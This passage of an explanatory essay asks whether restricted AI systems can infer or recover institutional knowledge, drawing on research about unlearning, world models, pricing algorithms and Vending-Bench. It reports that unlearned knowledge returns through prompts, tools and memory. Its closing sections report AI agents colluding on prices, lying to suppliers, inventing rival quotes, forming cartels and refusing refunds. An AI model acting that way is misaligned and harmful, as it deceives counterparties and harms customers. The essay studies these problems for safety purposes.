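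Prior knowledge can also suggest an answer where the data cannot. If the model's prior is that similar manufacturers make errors in about a fifth of their designs, a 20% rejection rate implies that the certifier recalculates nearly every design. The verdicts are no more informative than before, and the conclusion will be wrong if this manufacturer is unusually careless. But many institutions are similar enough for such guesses to be useful.

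*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, provides a rough measure of how often a model can answer without the records. It tested three language models on all 1,604 questions without the case files that contained the answers. At least two of the three models confidently gave the right answer to 190 questions (11.8%). *RECON* removed those questions because they did not test memory.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how related knowledge makes it easier to learn something that developers have withheld. They trained chess models on ordinary games in which the models saw replies to check but were never trained to predict them. In check positions, one such model assigned about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal had the king not been in check.

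When the two researchers restored the missing signal, the models learned to escape from check with between 0.10% and 0.78% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed. The share is between 3.1% and 7.5% if it includes the earlier warm-up steps, which contained none of the restored examples. The models also needed less data as they improved at the rest of chess. Marosi and Antal found a similar reduction in data when they withheld the programming language Rust from a model with 7 billion parameters.

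A stricter version trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred. These models also lacked the rule, but they had learned much of what makes a good reply. Among the legal replies to the first check of a new game, they ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training.

The control experiment fits Drexler's point about arbitrary facts rather well. Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct moves, creating a rule that was as hard to learn from scratch as the real one but had no connection with chess. Models that had already learned the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Similarly, the pump designer might quickly learn that a certifier worries about fatigue cracks, because metallurgy explains why anyone would. Metallurgy would help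 it much less in learning which form the certifier wants.

These experiments changed the models' weights, so the percentages do not apply to a system that reads its results from a database. The training method may also matter. *DETER* (2026) describes a method meant to make withheld knowledge harder to restore, by alternating ordinary training with steps that deliberately worsen a model's predictions on medical text.

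Filtering does keep a model ignorant in the meantime. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without medical text scored near chance on medical examinations, and that filtering became more effective as training compute grew. But information about institutions may be harder to filter out of engineering text than medicine is to filter out of general text. Books on pressure vessels discuss codes, inspections and approved welders alongside the stress calculations, so a developer who removed all the institutional material would lose some engineering too.

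### Conclusions that nobody wrote down

In the examples so far, some program or written note did the counting. A language model can also draw conclusions from scattered evidence during training, without writing down any steps.

The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and five places with meaningless names such as "City 50337". The five were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. A single distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so locating it takes several. When asked directly which city each name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, and identified City 50337 as Paris, although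 no training statement had named any of the five. When asked to choose a typical local food, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

"Connecting the Dots" calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. A model infers a hidden fact from many separate training examples, then uses it when none of those examples is in its prompt. When GPT-3.5 instead had up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, and could not reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities. Newer models reason much better about what is in their prompts, so the comparison is probably out of date.

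A second task was closer to the problem of the two inspectors. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, then tested whether the model could tell which. They calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. This is fewer than 290 because only one rate is unknown, it has only two possible values, and the standard of proof is lower. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but the probabilities they gave to the two values were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, and all eight GPT-4 models, by the coin in their training data. A model trained on a certifier's verdicts could presumably learn a pass rate in the same way.

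Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought 2024's models were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

Later tests have also given uneven results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, one of which always replied in German, then showed the models examples of a chatbot's behaviour and asked for its name. GPT-4o could name the German-speaking chatbot but not the other two, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could name none of them. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested simpler relations, such as whether *a* is less than *c* when the model has learned only that *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*. Performance varied with the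 complexity of the task.

A model may also infer connections that do not exist. *Generalization or Hallucination?* presents experiments on five language models and argues that a single mechanism produces both sound inferences and false ones. The model associates two concepts it has seen together, and the inference is correct if one actually bears on the other. An AI pump designer trained on its own results could therefore wrongly conclude that a certifier dislikes welded casings, when the welded designs had come from a less careful engineer.

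Some other findings matter more for a system that receives verdicts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models only to pick the riskier of two options. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky, although the training data contained only choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that another team trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and that it began to act more generally as though it were living in that century. Training on a narrow detail can bring out a whole background in this way only if the model already has that background.

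Evans, one of the researchers behind the city experiment, acknowledges in a short guide, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), that often nobody knows whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Evans also describes Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 experiments, in which recent models combined two or three separately learned facts without written steps, as a notable update on earlier work. It therefore seems unwise to treat the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as lasting limits. This kind of inference is difficult for developers to check because it leaves no written record.

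### How removed knowledge returns

A system can also regain institutional knowledge with almost no inference if someone puts it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain in *UnUnlearning* why this is hard to prevent. They imagine a model that understands a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Its developers then remove the tiger concept. They cannot also remove "big" and "striped", because the model needs both for zebras, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger in one sentence. The argument also holds for a model that never encountered tigers.

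This argument isn't backed by measurements, but it applies naturally to certifiers. An AI restricted to engineering needs the ideas of a requirement, a test and a rejected part even to understand a pressure test on a pump. If it then read in a letter that an outside body applies such tests to drawings, it would have most of what the developers had left out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how models trained on filtered text respond when someone supplies the missing knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), after removing biology documents that could help someone make weapons. The stronger of their two filters removed 8% to 10% of the documents. The filtered models' ignorance lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had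 removed.

The same researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that the models could read and use an unfamiliar fact, but it is weaker evidence that they could reason far beyond it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics stopped the models from using the abstracts. Every model's safeguards failed when the researchers both trained it further on the withheld text and put an abstract in the prompt.

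Models with hardly any factual knowledge can still make good use of what they read. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn few facts. One of them answered 3.9% of the questions in a standard test of factual recall, against 34.7% for an equivalent model with normal training. When the answers were in a supplied passage, the low-knowledge approach reduced the average calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.128 to 0.091. The training seems to have made the models somewhat better at judging when to trust the passage. That is useful in an engineering tool, but it does not prevent the tool from learning about institutions from a letter.

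An agent with search tools can fetch the missing facts itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used a common unlearning method to make models forget facts about public figures and the contents of certain books. They then gave the models tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the supposedly forgotten material the answers contained:

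| Material | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

After unlearning the public figures, the model scored 68.6 with tools, higher than the original model scored without tools. The original model scored 74.6 with tools, so unlearning lowered the agent's score by only six points. Chen and colleagues then trained the agent not to seek out the forgotten material, which lowered its score to 47.5, still slightly higher than the unlearned model's score without tools.

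The evidence about persistent memory is weaker. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, added a memory store to six models that had undergone unlearning, and five then gave answers closer to the forgotten ones. For the three based on Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 19.9% to 26.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but also state that the memory store never contained the forgotten facts. The scores count words shared with the correct answer, so the models may just have become better at phrasing answers in the expected style.

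Telling a model to ignore something it has read only partly works. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models that played characters in a scene and had to ignore events their characters could not have known about. Across the open-weight models in one study, including those events in the prompt raised the rate at which answers used them by an average of 60.7 percentage points. Replacing the events with what the character could have seen eliminated that increase. In another study, asking the model to first list what its character could perceive reduced such use by about 65%. By analogy, telling a model to ignore a certifier's letter would probably leave some of the letter's influence in place, while keeping the letter out of the prompt would prevent the model from using it directly.

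Deleting the certifier's letter may not be enough if the system has been running for months. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's memory may hold a fact in several derived forms, such as a summary of the original record, an entry in a search index or a line in a profile. Before the developers delete the letter, the pump-design AI may have condensed it into a sentence about what the certifier tends to reject and copied that sentence into its notes for the next design.

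## Does doing the job well require a model of the institution?

Developers who filter training text or delete a certifier's letters assume that an AI can still design and order pumps well without the knowledge this removes. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to challenge this assumption. It shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment. A pump designer's environment includes suppliers and a certifier, so an AI that deals with them well would seem to need a model of them. Whether it does depends on the theorem's definitions of "goal" and "model".

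### What the theorem proves

The four Google DeepMind researchers describe an environment as a set of states and a set of actions. *P* is the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent always sees which state it is in. In the pump business, the state might be "casting needed" and the action "order from A". If A's true on-time rate is 0.9, the next state is "arrived on time" with probability 0.9.

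A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such series. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The failure rate *δ* compares the agent with the best possible one. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth *n* or less is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

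Suppose an observer can find out which action such an agent would choose for each goal. The theorem states that the observer can then estimate every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For supplier A, with *P* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, this gives:

| Goal depth *n* | Complete orders | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.45 |
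| 3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.03 |

Each order takes up two sub-goals, placing it and getting a particular result, and the agent's opening move takes up one more.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose it has to place ten orders with A, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most *k* will arrive on time or that more than *k* will. When *k* is 8, "more than eight" is the better bet, with a 74% chance. When *k* is 9, "at most nine" is better, with a 65% chance. A competent agent therefore switches bets when *k* goes from 8 to 9. An agent with a failure rate of 10% has to switch at the same point, because the worse bet would reduce its chance of success by much more than a tenth. An observer who saw only this switch and knew the failure rate could conclude that A's on-time rate was between about 0.83 and 0.94.

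Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. The error bound for supplier A falls to 0.10 after 10 orders if *δ* is 0.1, after 18 if it is 0.5 and after 90 if it is 0.9. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have a good model if its competence extends to long enough goals.

Rare events are an exception. If one order in 1,000 ends with the supplier going bankrupt, the bound for an agent competent over 100 orders is about 0.003. That is three times the probability itself, so the agent could treat bankruptcy as impossible.

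Richens and colleagues also tried to recover models from agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps of random experience and 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. However, they had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it provides no evidence about whether agents built without a model would develop one.

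### One casting or a year's supply

A second theorem in the same paper concerns a myopic agent, one that is optimal for all goals that must be reached immediately after its first action. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from this agent's choices, so each probability could still have any value from 0 to 1.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. Told to get one casting on time, it will order from supplier A whether the on-time rates of suppliers A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same chance of producing a given result. Every choice is then optimal, whatever that chance is, so we can't infer the chance from the agent's choices.

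Managing a year's supply takes more than knowing which supplier is best. Suppose the pump designer will place 12 monthly orders with A, and each late delivery forces the manufacturer to have a casting made at a local workshop, which takes reservations only in January. To be 95% sure of having enough places, the system should reserve three if A's on-time rate is 0.9 and eight if it is 0.6, though A may be the best supplier in both cases. A system that regularly reserved the right number for suppliers of all kinds would have to contain their on-time rates, or something equivalent, somewhere in its workings.

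The second theorem shows only that one-step tasks don't require a world model, which is part of the appeal of short horizons as a safety rule. A myopic agent may still have one. For example, a language model trained on internet text contains a good deal of information about foundries, however short its next task is.

### Random choices, hidden states and narrower skills

The first theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, sees the full state of its environment and is good at every goal up to a certain depth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes all three assumptions.

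Agents often choose partly at random, as a purchasing system does when it occasionally tries a less familiar supplier. Cifuentes proved that such agents must also contain a model if their failure rate is below one half, but an observer can recover it less precisely. For supplier A and a failure rate of 10%, the bound after 100 orders is 0.05 instead of 0.03. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin to decide between the two bets would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices.

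Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs much less general skill than the original theorem assumed. The agent only has to choose well between two series of events. For example, it might have to bet either that A's next order will be late or that A's next *r* orders will all be on time. If A's on-time rate is 0.9, an optimal agent bets on the run of punctual orders when *r* is 21 and on the late order when *r* is 22. An observer who saw the agent switch bets at that point would know that A's rate was between 0.897 and 0.901. An observer can therefore learn precise information about a supplier from an agent's fairly narrow skills.

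The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can act at random until it happens to have taken the right action in the right state often enough, so it only has to judge well which bet to take at the start. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if delay counted against the agent, as it usually does in business.

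Another caveat matters more for institutions. If an agent's goals refer only to what it observes, it may not need the true probabilities. Suppose the developers judge the pump designer by its delivery log. The designer then has to predict what will appear in the log, and it needs to know what happens inside A's foundry only if that helps with the prediction.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is good at everything, as the original theorem requires. They proved that if goals can be long enough, any agent in a broad class of imperfect agents will fall short of the best possible performance on some goal by as large a proportion as one likes. They therefore tie each skill to a particular piece of the model. An agent that does well at goals that depend on a single transition must have a good estimate of that transition's probability, but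 its beliefs about everything else could be completely wrong. A pump designer that handled A's deliveries well would have a good estimate of A's on-time rate but might be badly mistaken about B's.

### What a good purchaser must know about a supplier

The "model" in these theorems is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and its contents depend on how the states are defined. If the only relevant states are "on time" and "late", good purchasing requires knowing only a probability, such as 0.9, and not who decides which orders A fills first, by what rules, or why. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved only that an agent's choices contain a model. They do not claim that the agent plans with it or, in any deeper sense, knows what it contains.

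This is compatible with how other researchers use the term. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. The aspects it should capture depend on what the agent has to predict and decide.

The theorem also requires a system that can pursue a range of goals. The proof needs only a small family of them, but they are requests no manager would make, such as ensuring that at most eight of ten castings arrive on time. A system trained for one purpose, such as keeping the cost of delays low, might have no sensible response to any of these requests, in which case the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem would come closer to applying if managers gave the system varied instructions, such as keeping stock low this quarter and then making sure that nothing delays a large shipment in March.

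Real suppliers also break the assumption that probabilities never change. Suppose A is overloaded one-ninth of the time, and delivers 50% of orders on time when overloaded and 95% otherwise. Its overall rate is still 90%. A single late delivery raises the probability that A is overloaded from 11% to 56%. If conditions at A stay the same until the next order, the chance that A delivers it on time is now 70%. If B's chance is a steady 80%, the next order should go to B.

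So a good purchasing system may need more than one number per supplier, because it has to track A's current condition as well as its average. An unnamed variable that rose after late deliveries and predicted more of them would be enough, even if nothing in the system represented A as "overloaded". The system would then have a richer model of how A behaves without modelling what happens inside A.

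### Being right only where it affects a choice

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm and colleagues give a precise way to state how much of a model an agent can do without when it learns from rewards. They argue that differences between models matter only if they affect the calculations the agent will actually make with them.

The calculation in question is the Bellman update, which estimates how good it is to be in a state *s*:

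value of *s* = expected value of [ *r* + *γ* *v*(*s′*) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, *v*(*s′*) is an estimate of how good that state is, and *γ* is a discount on the future. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in *s*, and the model determines how likely each *s′* is. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they produce the same updates for every pairing of a policy with a function. An agent that used only those policies and functions could swap one model for the other without changing its decisions.

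The smaller these sets are, the less accurate an agent's model needs to be. As *Deciding What to Model* (2022) explains, Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model of the environment qualifies if the sets contain every possible policy and function. More models qualify as the sets shrink, so an agent with only a few kinds of decision to make can use a crude one. This fits well with the theorems about general agents, which need the whole model because they must be ready for anything.

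A crude model of the institution may even work better than a detailed one. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models learned on the value equivalence principle can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, and can outperform conventionally trained models of the same capacity. A small model that has to predict everything has less capacity left for what the task requires.

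Suppose supplier A's late deliveries have two possible explanations. Its furnace may break down at random, or its foreman may put a larger customer's orders first whenever the two clash. Suppose also that, in either case, 10% of orders will be late and there is no warning of which ones. If the pump designer's only choice is whether to order from A, B or C, then a model that includes the furnace, a model that includes the foreman and a record of A's on-time rate are all value equivalent, because the system would make the same decisions with any of them.

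### When "why was A late?" starts to matter

The explanation becomes valuable once the system has an option whose result depends on it. Suppose a late casting costs the manufacturer $5,000, and A offers priority handling for $200 an order. Priority handling makes no difference if the furnace is to blame, but if the foreman is, it raises the on-time rate from 90% to 99%, which saves an average of $450 an order before the fee.

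Suppose also that the two explanations are equally likely. A system that couldn't distinguish them would do best to pay the fee every time, for an average gain of $25 an order. A system that could distinguish them would pay only when the foreman was to blame, for an average gain of $125. Identifying why A is late would therefore be worth $100 an order.

The system could also find out whether the fee works without a model of how foremen behave, by paying it on some orders but not others and tallying the results separately. It would need about 97 orders with the fee and 97 without, according to the same standard formula for comparing two rates that gave 290 decisions for each of the certifier's two inspectors. A human buyer who knew that foundries often favour their largest customers might settle the question with one phone call. In this example, understanding the institution mainly saves nearly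 200 trial orders.

Explanations also matter when circumstances change. Suppose A's castings tend to be late in weeks when its staff work overtime. Tiredness may be causing the delays, or the delays may be causing the overtime. A table of how often the two occur together fits both explanations, and it is all the system needs while A carries on as before. But if A bans overtime, deliveries will improve only if the first explanation is right.

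Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Richens and Everitt had earlier found that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. A purchasing system that runs for years will probably see many changes. It could relearn each supplier's on-time rate after each change, as systems that discount old results do, but some deliveries would be late each time while it relearned.

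Whether the system needs a model of the institution therefore depends largely on what its developers let it do. A system that can only choose between suppliers gains little from knowing why supplier A was late. If it can also pay for priority, offer A a longer contract or complain to A's manager, several of its decisions depend on who makes the choices at A and what they want.

### How much performance does ignorance cost?

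Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in response to Kumar and Garrabrant's post on human models. He summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter, arguing that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems and so have to provide a lot of information about what to do. A system that understands all of this information, in his view, necessarily has a model of people, even if only an implicit one. He argued that if developers insist on systems without human models, those systems won't be very useful and people will use other techniques.

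A yes-or-no requirement gives at most one bit of information about what somebody wants, so a system needs about 20 of them to pick out one design in a million. Useful work may involve far more requirements, many of which nobody thought to write down.

Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this. They noted that it is difficult to define a useful task without drawing on what people want, and that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. They also thought that some aspects of human thinking might be worth copying to improve performance, and that these could be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

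Shah's objection seems strong for a general assistant but considerably weaker for an AI that designs pumps, because a specification can list what people want without including information about the people. It might give a flow rate, a pressure, a maximum weight and a noise limit of 60 decibels. The noise limit may be there because the pump will stand next to a hospital ward, but the system can meet it without knowing what a hospital is. It would need to know about hospitals if the customer had forgotten to mention noise and expected the system to guess.

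This is close to the solution Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, in which people, or systems that do not model people, first turn a useful task into a well-specified one that does not depend on humans. Engineers have long written specifications of this kind. Nobody has an equivalent for negotiation or marketing, where the result that matters is another person's decision. Purchasing is in between, since an order for castings is easy to specify but a good relationship with a foundry is not.

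Some evidence also suggests that a deliberately incomplete model can improve performance. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents which can achieve a set of intended results must have a partial model that covers those results. They then used a language model to help a simulated robot arm plan how to rearrange blocks on a table. When they restricted the language model's predictions to actions likely to achieve something, the robot had fewer options to search through and earned higher rewards than with a full world model.

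Their robot did badly, however, when the restriction was wrong. In a test with three blocks, they gave the robot a perfect simulator and varied how accurately the robot identified the actions worth considering. Errors led to catastrophic failures when it had little time to search. Developers who decide in advance what a pump designer may ignore are taking a similar risk. The experiment also restricted only which predictions the language model made and left all its general knowledge in place, so it is weak evidence that a model without that knowledge would plan as well.

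The invented prices for the pump business allow a rough comparison. Choosing suppliers by a simple tally of deliveries gained about 13 more on-time castings per 100 orders than choosing at random. At $5,000 per late casting, that is worth $650 an order. Knowing why A was late added $100. With other prices, the explanation could be worth more than the tally, and explanations would also be worth more if a supplier's behaviour changed every month. But in this example, most of the benefit comes from knowledge that a restricted system could have.

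The remaining $100 per order lends some support to Shah's prediction that people will use other techniques. A manufacturer that placed 5,000 orders a year on these terms would lose $500,000 a year by keeping its system from learning about foremen, and a competitor with a general agent might not. The manufacturer could recover most of that money by leaving decisions about priority fees to a human buyer, who can phone the foundry and ask.

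## What have systems that learn from commercial feedback been seen to learn?

Nobody has yet put a domain-restricted AI in charge of buying castings, so the nearest evidence comes from pricing algorithms, which contain no concept of a company, a customer or a law, and language-model agents, which have a great deal of knowledge about business before they make their first sale. The pricing algorithms have still caused harm, so keeping knowledge of institutions out of a system is not enough to prevent it.

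### Learning to keep prices high

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms selling similar products, with a separate algorithm setting each firm's price. In each period the two algorithms chose from 15 prices at the same time, customers bought from one firm, the other or neither, and each algorithm received its own firm's profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

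They used Q-learning, one of the simplest ways to learn from rewards. Each algorithm keeps a table of numbers *Q*(*s*, *p*), which estimate how much profit it will eventually make if it charges price *p* in situation *s*. The situation is just the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm adjusts the entry it has just used:

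*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [ π + δ max *Q*(*s′*, *p′*) ]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just made, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest entry for that situation. α sets the speed of learning, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random, and does so less often over time.

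If the product costs $1 to make, two competing firms would each charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about $1.92. On a scale where 0% is the competitive level of profit and 100% is the monopoly level, the algorithms averaged between 70% and 90% across the learning speeds the economists tried. In the setting they examined most closely, the figure was 85%, which is the profit both firms would earn by charging about $1.77.

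At that price, either firm could raise its profit by about 9% for one period by cutting its price to $1.60. But if the rival reacted and both fell to the competitive price, the firm that cut first would lose about three times that gain in a single period. The algorithms had learned to react roughly like this. After they had finished learning, the economists forced one algorithm to undercut the other once. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both moved back towards their old prices over the following few periods. The firm that made the first cut nearly always lost more than it gained.

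Nothing in the table represents a rival firm, a threat or an agreement. Some of its entries still amount to a policy of charging less after a rival has charged less, and customers paid more as a result. Adding firms weakened this effect but did not eliminate it. Average profits were 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three firms and 56% with four.

### How far the pricing result reaches

The most practical objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly. In the setting with the 85% result, their choices took about 850,000 periods on average to settle. A firm that changed its price once a day would wait more than 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would wait about 19 months. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued that such slow learning tells us little about real markets.

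Calvano and his co-authors answered that firms can train such algorithms in a simulator before using them. But an algorithm trained this way has adapted to one particular opponent. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also from 2022, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired algorithms that had learned to charge high prices with opponents they had not trained with. Prices consistently fell back to the competitive level. High prices survived better when the researchers gave the algorithms a smaller range of strategies, because simpler strategies depended less on the behaviour of one opponent. Restricting an algorithm to simple strategies therefore does not in itself prevent high prices.

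A second dispute is whether the algorithms collude at all. In *Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to poor exploration, arguing that the algorithms stop experimenting before they discover how profitable undercutting would be. Whether they are right affects the choice of remedy and whether the behaviour should be called a strategy, but customers pay the same price either way.

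Calvano and his co-authors found that when their pricing algorithms gave future profits less weight, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, profits dropped to about 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This seems to favour the myopic agents that some safety researchers have proposed. But Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* that even algorithms that gave future profits no weight could end up near monopoly prices if they learned only from the price they had actually charged. When the algorithms could also work out what other prices would have earned them, they priced competitively.

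Banchio and Skrzypacz reported a similar pattern for auctions in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. In auctions where the winner pays its own bid, Q-learning bidders learned to keep their bids low, at the seller's expense. They competed harder when they were told after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. In both studies the algorithms did more harm when they had less information, so withholding facts does not always make a learning system safer.

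In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu give some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. They had no published list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how finely each station adjusted its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the rise took about a year to appear, which fits gradual learning. However, the researchers couldn't examine the software, so the study can't show that the stations' programs had learned what Calvano's did.

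The pricing experiments suggest that the pump designer's developers should worry about what it controls as well as what it knows. A system that quotes prices, sees what a competitor charged last week and is rewarded according to profit has everything the 3,375-entry table had, while one that only designs and orders does not. The experiments also depended on hundreds of thousands of easily run trials, whereas a certifier might issue only 20 verdicts a year.

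Prior knowledge can replace most of those trials. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Their agents saw recent prices and profits and kept written notes of their plans and insights. They reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went.

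### A simulated year with a vending machine

The richest evidence on language-model agents in business comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run shops. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, pays $2 a day for the location, and has a year to make money. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. It goes out of business if it misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

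The agent needs its note-taking and reminder tools because a year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an offer. The agent can haggle, unlike the agents in *MerchantBench*, which paid whatever price the supplier listed that day. Deliveries also arrive late, trusted suppliers close down, and customers demand refunds. Under the agent's instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

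Andon Labs runs the test in two forms. In the solo version, a single agent operates without competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with or undercut one another. Press reports have sometimes confused the two. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average in competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the model's solo result. The price agreements and broken truces described in the same article do come from Arena games.

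The table gives solo results next to the conduct that Andon Labs reported from both versions of the test, mostly in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, proposed or joined cartels |
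| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |

The most profitable model in the table was also the most honest, so an agent evidently doesn't need to cheat to do well here. Andon Labs attributes high scores mainly to working steadily all year and buying cheaply, either by negotiating patiently or by finding better suppliers.

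None of these agents was domain-restricted. All of them had been trained on text about wholesalers, haggling and competition law before the simulated year began. So for each kind of misconduct, we need to ask whether the agent learned it from results during the run or had learned it earlier. The earlier source could be pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, or later training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) favours later training, arguing that models misbehave if their training environment rewards them for it. Observing a run can't show which kind of training was responsible, but it can sometimes show whether the agent learned the misconduct before the run or during it.

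### Suppliers and invented quotes

Choosing suppliers is the ordinary, useful part of the job. The agents had to learn it from the run, because no training text could tell them which simulated wholesaler would go bankrupt, and some learned it badly. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before it had an order specification and then found that the company had closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

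Better agents bargained, and several lied while doing it. Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. According to the website Claude World, the agent had been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier after getting a 40% price cut. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 each claimed to have a lower quote from a rival distributor.

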